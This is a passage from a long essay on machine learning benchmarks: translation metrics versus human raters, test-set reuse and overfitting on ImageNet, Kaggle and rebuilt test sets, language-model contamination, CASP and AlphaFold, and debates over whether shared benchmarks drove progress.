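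Lavie and colleagues tested whether such tuning damages the metrics. They repeated the system-level comparison using only systems that were very unlikely to have used a metric as a target, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET22's agreement with the raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, matching BLEU's. Agreement rose as much or more for related metrics, but hardly changed for BLEU, chrF and GPT-4.1. The smaller group also differs from the full one in design, so tuning may not explain the whole rise. But the improvement was largest for the metrics developers are most likely to use as targets.

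BLEU has probably stayed stable here because few developers now tune their systems to it. A metric's agreement with human raters can therefore fall after researchers adopt it. They have to keep checking it against new ratings, because a single validation like the one in the IBM paper cannot reveal the decline.

WMT repeats the test every year, and language models have since taken the lead. A report by the Chinese company Tencent on its own translation models, *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), reproduces the 2026 results for eight language pairs. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which judged translations without references, had the highest average of the official entries. Its agreement at the system level was 0.924, compared with 0.890 for chrF, 0.885 for a variant of BLEU and 0.862 for COMET22. Its lead was larger at the segment level, where it scored 0.736, compared with 0.601 for chrF, 0.566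 for the BLEU variant and 0.610 for COMET22. The organisers used a different segment-level measure from the year before, so the figures cannot show how much the models improved. The references also changed. WMT (2026) announced that they would come from edited or synthetic translations, which may have affected the metrics that depend on them.

Researchers could demote BLEU, notice the trouble with COMET22 and promote language models because they had human ratings for comparison. The validity premise did not have to hold for any particular score, as long as researchers could detect a bad score by checking it against something they trusted more.

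### When the raters disagree

The argument assumes that human ratings deserve this trust, but people disagree about translations. For its report, Tencent asked ten professional annotators to rate 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ratings of each translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points. English translation experts then revised the ratings and averaged them to create a gold standard. Given two translations of the same text, the average annotator agreed with the gold standard about which was better only 54.7 per cent of the time, and the best annotator 61.3 per cent.

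Tencent contrasts this with its own metric, TransRubric, whose scores for the same translation varied by only about 3 points over ten runs. The comparison makes the metric look better than it is, because one judge who repeats a rating will usually vary less than ten judges do. Since a metric can give the same wrong score ten times, TransRubric's agreement with the gold standard is more informative. It was 59.9 per cent, higher than that of seven of the ten annotators.

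Much of this disagreement averages out when the ratings are used to rank systems. Suppose two systems each translate 500 passages and every translation gets one rating. If raters vary by 16 points and their errors are independent, the disagreement adds a margin of only about 2 points either way to the difference between the systems' averages. Raters can therefore establish which system is better even when they disagree about individual translations, unless the systems are very close, so system-level results deserve more confidence than segment-level ones.

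Averaging does not help when groups of raters want different things. In the IBM test, the English speakers found a clear difference between the two human translators, but the Chinese speakers found no significant one. Papineni and colleagues suggested that the Chinese speakers, who could read the originals, paid more attention to content than to fluency. Adding judges to either group would only have made that group's average score more precise.

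Such differences can change the result of a competition. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in the output of the best systems from WMT's 2020 competition, with the whole document in view. The translators ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd workers WMT had used, and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. If the professionals are the better judges, researchers who validated a metric against the crowd workers would have chosen it for agreeing with the wrong people. Researchers need a reason from outside the ratings to prefer the professionals, such as their training and their access to the full document.

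The 2025 WMT data show that raters' reliability also depends on the kind of error. Some systems translated English into Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, and the automatic filter that selected systems for human rating did not catch this. Lavie and colleagues tested how well a second annotator and the metrics identified translations that the first annotator had rated below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, the second annotator scored 86 per cent, GPT-4.1 74 per cent and BLEU 18 per cent. For Russian, where such low ratings were rarer, the second annotator scored 13 per cent, about the same as the metrics. Human raters can therefore expose a metric that misses an obvious failure, but they are a much weaker check on it where they disagree about what counts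 as a failure.

WMT's challenge sets use cases where people are likely to agree. Participants called breakers submit examples designed to make metrics fail, and entrants then run their metrics on them without being told which examples are traps. In 2025 these sets showed that metrics could give good scores to fluent text that had little to do with the original, even though people would readily agree that such a translation is bad.

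The competition still depends on finding enough human raters for everything subtler. In July 2026 the WMT organisers removed English–Korean from the metrics task because they could not obtain human ratings for it.

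## ImageNet: which results survive repeated testing

Translation researchers found the faults in their metrics because they kept collecting new human ratings. Image recognition researchers, by contrast, scored one model after another on the same public test set for most of a decade, although in statistical theory such scores may come to reflect only that set. Several groups later tested the models on new data, which makes ImageNet the best case for judging the replication premise.

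### The challenge and the 2012 result

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that crowd workers sorted into over 20,000 categories from WordNet. In 2010 its organisers began the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual competition that used part of the collection. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories and 50,000 labelled validation images for checking their progress. The final test used another 150,000 images. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct category was not among the model's five most probable answers. The stricter top-1 error is the share for which the model's most probable answer is wrong.

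In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet challenge with a neural network now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The runner-up's classifiers used hand-designed image features, whereas AlexNet learned its own from the pixels. It had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two graphics processors.

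The 15.3 per cent error came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Averaging five networks trained only on the challenge data gave an error of 16.4 per cent. A single network trained on that data had an error of 18.2 per cent, which was still eight percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

The winning error was 28.2 per cent in 2010. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it fell to 6.7 per cent in 2014, 3.57 per cent in 2015 and 2.25 per cent in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. The organisers changed the categories twice in the early years, but Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, consider the results comparable because the number of categories and images stayed the same. The difficulty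 could still have differed, so AlexNet offers a better check. A single network of this design had an error of 17.0 per cent on the 2010 data and 18.2 per cent on the 2012 data, a small difference compared with the fall in the winning error.

The organisers did not publish the test labels after 2010, so the Toronto team could not score every variant on the test images. It used the validation images instead and found that validation and test error rates differed by no more than 0.1 points. Most other researchers also developed and tested their models on the validation set, so its 50,000 publicly labelled images were, in practice, the field's main test set.

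### Why a public test set should wear out

Suppose that researchers fix k models before anyone sees the n test images. The chance that a given model's measured accuracy is wrong by ε or more shrinks quickly as n grows. Adding up these chances for all the models gives a standard bound:

P(at least one accuracy is wrong by ε or more) ≤ 2k · e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 models and 50,000 images, the right-hand side equals 5 per cent when ε is about 0.01, so all 1,000 measured accuracies are within about 1 percentage point of their true values, with 95 per cent confidence. A million models would widen the margin only to 1.3 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) used a sharper calculation and found that 257,397 models of typical accuracy could be tested on the ImageNet validation set with a margin of 1 point.

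The bound fails when researchers choose a model based on earlier scores. Suppose an entrant submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 50,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set scores close to 50 per cent. The entrant reverses all the answers in every set that scored below 50 per cent, then combines the 1,000 sets by majority vote. Each set now agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. The combined entry will score about 54.5 per cent on this test and 50 per cent on any new one. The first 1,000 scores were all accurate to within about a point, and only the combined entry's score is misleading.

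For adaptive choices of this kind, the worst-case error is on the order of √(k/n) for k models and n test images. With 1,000 models and 50,000 images, that is √0.02, or about 14 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. Quadrupling the number of submissions doubles this error, so it grows much faster than the margin for fixed models.

Practice went far beyond what the theory covers on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images in ten categories. It has 10,000 test images, and Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on it. If each paper tested one model, the worst-case error would exceed 100 points, so the theory guarantees nothing. Researchers kept the changes that raised the score, as the speech researchers who tested themselves every hour did, though they weren't submitting random answers.

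### Rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the original source, and hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to pick out the images that belonged to each category. They then tested a decade of existing models, trained on the original data, on the new sets.

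Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 per cent, equivalent to losing about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as these ImageNet results (top-1 accuracy) show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
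| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (no neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The changes at the top mean little, because PNASNet and NASNet had the same accuracy on the new images.

Chance cannot explain the fall in accuracy, since with 10,000 images it accounts for about a point. Either the models had adapted to the old test images or the new images were harder. To separate these explanations, Recht and colleagues compared earlier models with later ones. The later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if adaptation were the cause, they should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the relationship was roughly

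new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A 10-point lead on the old images became a lead of about 11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69, a 10-point lead became about 17.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder and showed how easily this can happen. They drew three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, which differed in the average share of crowd workers who had selected each image as an example of its category. When that share was 93 per cent, the models did 2.1 points better than on the original set. At 85 per cent they did 3.2 points worse, and at 73 per cent 11.8 points worse. The choice of images alone changed accuracy by about as much as the gap between the best networks and the weakest ones developed after AlexNet. However, it does not fully explain the drop, because workers selected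 the original images 71 per cent of the time, and the new set closest to that figure had the largest drop.

The slope is weaker evidence against overfitting than it seems. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which every network has a level of skill, every image has a level of difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer follows a normal curve. Under this model, making all the new images harder by the same amount is enough to produce a slope above 1 for networks in the relevant range of accuracy. If AlexNet's drop in accuracy measures the extra difficulty, the best network should have fallen from 82.9 to about 73.7 per cent, but it fell to 72.2. The missing 1.5 points could be noise or mild overfitting. Recht and colleagues also concede that they cannot rule out overfitting that lowered every network's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount. Neither form of overfitting would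 have changed the ranking of the networks much.

### Two test sets from one pool

A cleaner test of overfitting needs two sets of test items drawn at random from one pool, so that neither is harder than the other. Competitors would test themselves repeatedly on one set and once on the other. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, works this way. Entrants submit answers for all the test items without knowing which belong to which set. During the contest they see only their score on one set, called the public set. Their score on the other, the private set, decides the winner.

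Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, the average gap between the two scores was mostly between −2 and +2 points and was as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. Four of these had very little test data. One, for example, had 90 public test items, and another had about 4,000 items from only seven people. In the fifth, the organisers had not split the items properly at random.

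The best submissions have usually had the most tuning, so Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top 10 per cent in each contest. In one of the four largest competitions, these entries' public scores were about a point too high, and in another they were about a point too low. The gaps were often larger than chance alone would produce, especially among top entries, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against it.

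They chose not to study changes in rank, because when hundreds of entrants have nearly the same score, chance alone can move a team many places between the public and private test sets. They compared the scores instead, which changed little on new items from the same pool. Scores fell on the rebuilt ImageNet images, which came from a new round of collection. Changes in the data seem to affect accuracy figures far more than repeated testing does.

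### ImageNot

Recht and colleagues tried to copy ImageNet, but *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) introduced a dataset of the same name built to resemble it as little as possible. ImageNot matches the ImageNet challenge data in size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each, but shares none of its categories. ImageNet includes 147 kinds of dog, whereas ImageNot's categories are arbitrary and mostly unrelated. People checked ImageNet's labels. ImageNot's labels came from a language model that matched captions from a web crawl to dictionary definitions, and many are wrong because nobody checked them.

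They trained six well-known network designs from scratch on the new data, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). Because they knew which order to expect, they could have kept adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they decided in advance to adjust only a few training settings, such as the learning rate, and gave every design the same options and number of attempts. This may have kept some designs from reaching their best performance.

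The best network reached an accuracy of about 50 per cent on ImageNot, compared with about 85 per cent on ImageNet, but the six networks ranked in the same order on both. A straight line predicted ImageNot accuracy from ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly (an adjusted R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). The slope was 0.46, so a lead of 10 points on ImageNet became a lead of about 4.6 on ImageNot. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, only the top two changed places, and their results were too close to tell apart.

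The matching order is weaker evidence than the one-in-720 odds of a chance match imply, because the six designs span a decade of rapid improvement and AlexNet would come last on almost any reasonable dataset. The harder part was ordering two close pairs, DenseNet with ResNet and ConvNeXt with EfficientNet. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that ImageNot could have led to the same improvements if researchers had used it instead. Their experiment supports part of this claim by showing that these designs would have counted as advances on ImageNot, but it cannot show that researchers using the dataset would have invented them.

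### Rankings as the product of a benchmark

Wrong labels can change models' accuracy without changing their ranking, as long as the errors don't favour one model over another. For example, replacing 30 per cent of a benchmark's labels at random would lower one model's accuracy from 80 per cent to about 56 per cent and another's from 70 per cent to about 49 per cent, leaving the first model ahead. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a later proof by Hardt's group that, with unreliable annotators, the best way to compare models is to collect a single label for each item. Researchers often pay several people to label the same image, but for this purpose they would do better to label more images.

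Hardt calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, and the replication premise is sound for rankings on ImageNet. An engineer choosing a network for a new set of photographs can reasonably start with the one that did best on ImageNet. But to find out whether it is accurate enough to be useful, she has to test it on her own photographs.

Claims that machines outperform people also depend on the accuracy figures, so they can be wrong even when a benchmark ranks the machines correctly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* puts the top-5 error of a trained human at about 5 per cent and says that the 2015 winner was the first to beat it. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested, from 2018, had a top-5 error of about 4 per cent on the original images and 10 per cent on the new ones. They did not measure human performance on the new ImageNet images, but in a small experiment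 on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for the models as on the old ones.

### Why the test sets lasted

Researchers have offered several reasons why the worst case did not happen on ImageNet. One, from Mania and colleagues, is that the models make similar mistakes. Across the 66 ImageNet models they examined, two models were both right or both wrong about an image 85 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 62 per cent expected if they erred independently. When two models fail on mostly the same images, a test set that is too easy raises both scores, and their order stays the same. A thousand similar models also have fewer chances of a lucky score than a thousand unrelated ones. When the calculation accounts for similarity, the guarantee for models fixed in advance covers about four times as many models. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity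 can also help when researchers adapt to earlier scores, but their ImageNet figures do not cover that case.

The number of categories may matter too. In a yes-or-no test, an entrant who learns that an answer is wrong also learns the right one, but with 1,000 categories, 999 possibilities remain. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case error shrinks as the number of categories grows. For 1,000 models, 50,000 images and 1,000 categories, their bound is about 2 points before constants and logarithmic factors, instead of 14. The number of categories cannot be the whole explanation, because forty of the Kaggle competitions used a score normally meant for two-category problems, and most of these also showed little sign of overfitting.

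A third explanation is that researchers may limit overfitting without meaning to. Avrim Blum and Hardt noted that this could happen if researchers pay attention only to models that beat the best result so far. The rule is similar to that of the Ladder, a leaderboard they designed to limit overfitting by restricting what entrants learn from their scores. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) gives an improved algorithm of this type and a new attack for testing such leaderboards.

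Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring one explanation to another, and Mania and colleagues expect several to be true at once. Which explanations are true matters for new benchmarks, because researchers have less reason to expect a public test set to last as long as ImageNet's did if their methods fail in very different ways or their tests have only two possible answers.

### Language models

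Hardt argues that two changes have made rankings of language models less stable. ImageNet entrants mostly trained on the same images, so a better score usually meant a better method. Companies train language models on huge collections of web text whose contents outsiders do not know. One model may have trained on the test questions, or many like them, while another has not. Hardt compares the first model to a weaker student who prepared better for the exam. This problem differs from the reuse of ImageNet's validation set, because vision researchers learned about the answers indirectly, from their scores, while a language model can train on the answers themselves.

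The second change is that developers use one language model for almost any task, so benchmarks combine many tasks into a single ranking. That ranking can depend on models that nobody would choose. Suppose the organisers run two strong models, A and B, on three tests and rank them by their average place.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, when only A and B compete | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
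| B, when only A and B compete | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after C and D join | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after C and D join | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

Two weaker models, C and D, come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. If the organisers average the raw scores instead, new entrants cannot reverse the order, but the tests on which scores vary most will dominate the result. Hardt draws on the theory of voting, where no method of combining rankings is perfect. He reports that the more diverse a benchmark's tasks, the more sensitive its ranking is to irrelevant changes such as adding C and D.

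One remedy is to keep replacing the test. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) treats leaked test data as the most important danger in evaluating generative AI models. It recommends that researchers consider a test leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over a network. By that standard, almost every public benchmark has leaked. The paper proposes relying on competitions like Kaggle's, which supply a steady stream of new tasks. New tasks protect the ranking within each contest, but they make results hard to compare across contests, so it is less clear how much the field has improved from one year to the next.

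Another approach, the dynamic benchmark, alternates between training models and collecting new items that they get wrong. It is supposed to stay difficult as models improve, but Hardt's group has proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds. New items also need correct answers, which become harder to obtain as models become more capable than the people checking them. Models can serve as judges, but they are biased in their own favour, and correcting this bias requires human labels, which reduces the labour saved. Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

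The most direct evidence on rankings comes from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), who compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. Without further training, the models' order on one benchmark was a poor guide to their order on another. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training data for each task before testing it, so that none had an advantage in preparation. The rankings then agreed much more closely across all the benchmarks, and models from the same family came out in nearly the same order on each one. The full table of scores could be approximated by assigning one number to each model and one to each benchmark, then multiplying them. If this agreement holds more widely, it also makes combining tasks easier, because tests that rank models in the same order will produce the same overall ranking however the organisers combine them.

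This result suggests that unequal preparation had disturbed the rankings more than anything inherent in language models. The method restores something like the conditions of the ImageNet challenge, in which everyone trained on the same data for the same task. But it ranks models by their performance after extra training, while most people use a language model as the company released it. For them, a better-prepared model may be the better choice.

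## Whether shared benchmarks caused the progress, and what they left out

The ranking of models on ImageNet held up on new data, so researchers who followed the benchmark were following real differences between methods. This does not show that the benchmark caused the field's progress, because over the same years computers became far more powerful, datasets grew and companies spent billions of dollars on research. Testing the causal claim requires asking how the field would have fared without shared benchmarks.

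### Donoho's counterfactual

Donoho makes the strongest claim, that data sharing, code sharing and challenges drove the progress, and that deep learning was merely the method that happened to benefit. He argues that other methods could have produced many striking improvements even without the breakthroughs of neural networks in 2012 and of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017.

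His main example is AlexNet. A later design by Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2020) matches AlexNet's gain on ImageNet, and he considers designs of this kind easier to explain and thinks they need much less compute to run. He argues that if someone had entered such a design in 2012, it might have attracted the attention and money that went to AlexNet, and other researchers would have kept improving it.

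The example is weaker than it looks, because the rival design appeared eight years after AlexNet and its title describes it as a deep network. The example suggests that a different deep network could have won in 2012, but not that a different kind of method could have won, or that anyone knew then how to build the rival.

ImageNet's results also count against him. Two years of competition improved the older methods by only 2 points, while a single network of AlexNet's design, trained on the same images, was another 8 points better. The contest was the same for both, so the larger gain came from the method.

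Donoho could reply that the older methods never received comparable investment. He says industry put thousands of highly paid researchers and billions of dollars of computing into deep learning, and that other methods would have improved similarly with the same support. But this reply makes investment a cause of the progress alongside the research practices, and the example can't separate their effects.

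He has better evidence from earlier decades. He says challenges repeatedly took the recognition of faces, fingerprints, irises, voices and text from poor performance to human level, with methods that predate deep learning. If the methods changed from case to case and the practices stayed the same, the practices are a plausible common cause. Speech recognition does not fit this pattern, however. Recognisers were still far from human accuracy on Switchboard when progress stalled around 2000. Significant reductions in error came later, with deep neural networks, although the benchmark had been available throughout.

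### Computing power, data and money

Donoho himself estimates that the world's computing capacity is perhaps 10,000 times what it was when the smartphone era began, and that better hardware and software for machine learning added another factor of 1,000. He calls the strategy of training ever larger models on ever more data "brutal scaling". He accepts that it worked for a decade but describes it as a speculative bet that paid off through luck.

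The companies that scaled up the most also stopped sharing, which allows a partial test of his claim. By 2023, he writes, the large laboratories other than Meta often withheld their data and models. If open practices were the main cause of progress, these laboratories should have fallen behind. Instead they had an advantage, which he expected to be temporary. Benjamin Recht, who led the rebuilding of ImageNet's test set, recalls in *Benchmarking Culture* (2026) that OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 with "a press release formatted like a paper", and that the model still impressed people. OpenAI could therefore make a major advance without sharing its data or code, but it built on published research, including the transformer, and still advertised the model with test scores. The case suggests that major advances don't require continued sharing, but it is little help in judging whether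 they require measurement.

These rival causes are also hard to separate from the benchmarks. ImageNet was a large dataset, and AlexNet could not have learned its 60 million parameters from a small one. The investment came after AlexNet's win showed companies what to invest in. Recht writes, while joking about single-cause explanations, that "the ImageNet Challenge is why we use neural networks today". Because ImageNet directed the money, it deserves some credit for what the money achieved, even if the same money would have achieved much less with the computers of 1990.

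### The benchmarks nobody remembers

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that if the progress in AI is real, benchmarks must in some sense have worked. Inferring a cause from success in this way is open to selection bias. Suppose 100 problems get benchmarks, and researchers then make rapid progress on 20 of them only because computers became faster. People forget the other 80. A historian who studies the 20 successes will find a benchmark in every case, even though the benchmarks had no effect.

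Donoho counts thousands of challenges with millions of entries, but his argument draws on a few famous ones. Less successful cases are easy to find. From 1999 to 2007 the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of common tasks in information retrieval, ran a question-answering contest. In 2006 IBM tried a system built for that contest on questions from the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it did not work well enough. Church and Valia Kordoni recount in a 2022 essay that IBM needed five more years to beat the best human players, probably with a very different system.

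In another case, researchers had benchmarks but progress on them was slow. In *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a graph she saw in a talk. It tracked certified robustness, which is how well a model provably performs when someone alters its inputs within set limits. Each paper in the graph had advanced the state of the art on standard benchmarks, yet the total improvement over seven or eight years was small. This is a second-hand report of one graph, but a history of successes leaves out cases like it.

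### CASP and AlphaFold

The protein-structure contest CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a fairer test, because it had run for more than two decades before its breakthrough. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids far more easily than they can measure the shape. Roughly every two years since 1994, CASP's organisers have given entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public and asked them to predict the shapes. Each round uses new proteins, so entrants cannot tune their methods to the test data.

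The main score is the global distance test (GDT). A program lays the predicted shape over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within a certain distance of their measured positions. It repeats this for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and averages the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a prediction places 40 per cent of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 60 per cent within 2, 80 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 70.

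The hardest proteins are those with no known relative whose shape an entrant could use as a template. Between 2006 and 2016, the best group's median score on them was around 30 to 40. In 2018 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, entered AlphaFold, a system that used neural networks, and the best median rose to nearly 60. In 2020 a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, reached a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and about 92 across all the proteins in the contest.

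Donoho supports his case with CASP, which he says followed all three of his practices rigorously and gradually improved predictions for three decades. He complains that DeepMind took the credit after deploying overwhelming computing power. AlphaFold did build on earlier academic work, including methods for inferring which parts of a protein touch. But on the hardest proteins, scores changed little for years while the practices were in place, then jumped when DeepMind entered with neural networks and money. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures that biologists had started in 1971, long before the contest.

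CASP's clearest contribution was to make DeepMind's result credible. Recht finds it remarkable that people declared protein folding solved because a program did well in a machine learning competition. They had good reason to trust the competition, since DeepMind had not chosen the proteins and could not have looked up the answers. CASP also gave computer scientists a precise problem and a record of earlier attempts. Without CASP, DeepMind might still have built a similar system, but biologists would probably have taken longer to believe in it.

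CASP and ImageNet support a weaker causal claim than Donoho's. In both cases, the benchmark quickly revealed a large improvement and convinced people outside the winning team. But the improvement also required a new method, enough data and the computing power to use them. A benchmark can speed up progress by attracting researchers and funding to methods that work, but it may do little until such a method exists.

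### Fewer datasets and fewer methods

When a benchmark attracts researchers and money to one problem, other problems get less of both. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets researchers used, using Papers with Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to their code and data. Church and Kordoni report that the study found dataset use had become more concentrated over time. Datasets from only twelve institutions, including Stanford, Princeton, Microsoft and Google, accounted for half of the use.

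Church and Kordoni were surprised that the list omitted the Linguistic Data Consortium and the US National Library of Medicine, two major suppliers of research data. They suspect the website covers machine learning better than speech or medicine, and universities better than companies and governments. The figures may therefore exaggerate the concentration across AI as a whole, and they don't show whether the popular datasets were poor choices.

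*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises Koch and Peterson's (2024) broader argument that benchmarks encourage a scientific monoculture, in which a whole field pursues one or two values, such as accuracy, with one family of methods. Several established approaches, including support vector machines, boosting and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to narrow benchmarks, which suited deep learning because its scores reliably improve with more data and computing power. If a researcher can publish in a prestigious venue only by beating the best score, the safest project is a small improvement to a method that already works.

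The timing does not prove their point, because the older methods may have faded because they were worse. Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from Donoho, who defends benchmarks. He observes that researchers treat decision trees and related methods as outdated, although these often suit tabular data better. He suspects that deep learning gained ground partly because its shared code was more polished and convenient. If few people then enter tree-based methods in challenges, nobody learns how they compare with deep learning. He adds that the field gives little credit for matching the best score with far fewer resources.

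The choice of benchmark can also decide which method wins. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports that changing the tasks included in several widely used sets of benchmarks could significantly alter the relative performance of algorithms. A method may therefore gain a field's attention because somebody happened to build a benchmark that suited it. This finding is compatible with ImageNet's stable rankings, which come from comparing methods on the same type of task.

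### Chasing the top score

Church and Kordoni use "SOTA-chasing" (from "state of the art") for papers that report a record score but add little of lasting value. They argue that it has made computational linguistics less welcoming to other disciplines. Reviewers sometimes remark that hand-built resources such as WordNet are no longer relevant because the neural language model BERT works so well. At a 2014 workshop in honour of the linguist Charles Fillmore, Church and Kordoni realised that many people who used to attend the field's main conference no longer felt welcome there. By 2021 that conference's search page suggested datasets and models as topics, while its programme committee was still organised around older subject areas.

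Church and Kordoni are experienced observers, but their testimony can't show how much of the change is due to benchmarks. The success of neural networks could have pushed linguists aside even without leaderboards. Church and Kordoni themselves blame a lack of leadership and poor reviewing, and a field could improve both while keeping its common tasks.

Church and Kordoni prefer the model of TREC, whose participants must sign a form promising not to advertise their results. In one TREC task, neural language models did best, other neural networks came next and traditional search methods did worst. That finding is useful even to people who don't care who won. By contrast, a 2019 question-answering contest used 18 datasets, six each for training, validation and testing. Its organisers had hoped to learn how well systems transfer between kinds of data, but they gave the most prominence to a leaderboard.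 Church and Kordoni suggest that the organisers could have varied which datasets went into each group, to learn when training on one kind of question helps with another. The drawbacks of competition therefore depend partly on what organisers choose to report.

### Recht's account of the mechanism

Recht (2025), in *Metascience of Pull Requests*, agrees with Donoho that frictionless reproducibility has been the main driver of progress in machine learning. He compares it to distributed optimisation, in which many computers work on one problem and exchange intermediate results. Similarly, each research group starts from the best published method, changes something and shares the new code. Others can run the code to judge whether the change helps, so they do not need a long proof. Recht considers the comparison a promising subject for study, and complains that his colleagues would rather develop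 more statistical tests than find out why the practice works.

The comparison also suggests how a field could get stuck. Groups that keep only changes that raise the score will quickly improve the current method, but they may never reach a better one that starts out with lower scores. Neural networks had decades of development before they won the ImageNet challenge. If every paper in those decades had needed a record score, fewer researchers could have worked on neural networks.

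In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht describes how evaluation narrows the questions that researchers ask. People make an evaluation quantitative so that it is fair to everyone, and they average over many cases so that it covers many situations. Together, these choices turn the evaluation into a problem of statistical prediction, which is what machine learning is good at. Negative results have no place in this system. Nobody can establish that one thing is impossible to predict from another, he says, because someone will change the rules slightly and predict it.

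Recht worries most about the loss of openness. Researchers can try different prompts on a company's closed model, but they cannot examine how the company built it. Even if the company releases the trained model, outsiders usually do not know what data it was trained on. The only firm requirement he proposes for the field is therefore stronger norms for sharing code, data and models. More sharing would help researchers build on the best methods, but would not by itself draw them to neglected problems.

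### When concentration pays

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a common task produces progress by concentrating researchers on one problem. If 20 groups each find one useful improvement a year to the same problem and share their results, each group can start the next year with 20 improvements, rather than the one it would have if they had all worked on unrelated problems. Donoho similarly argues that without shared practices, far fewer people would have contributed to each problem, and doubts about individual results would have drained the community's enthusiasm.

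A benchmark can also break up an existing monoculture. AlexNet's results were hard to dismiss, so its designers did not have to persuade supporters of hand-designed features that learned ones were better in principle. Koch and Peterson partly blame this kind of benchmark for the dominance of deep learning, but it had first given deep learning a way to overcome rival methods.

The reply holds only if the benchmark measures what researchers want. If it doesn't, 20 groups that pool their efforts on it make faster progress towards the wrong thing. Critics doubt that current benchmarks meet this condition. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, argue that the datasets often result from arbitrary choices and do not capture the breadth of the tasks they are supposed to measure. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that companies highlight when they release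 models. Many are presented as measuring knowledge or reasoning in general, but mostly test science and technical subjects, especially mathematics. Companies that compete on them have an incentive to improve their models at mathematics even where users need something else.

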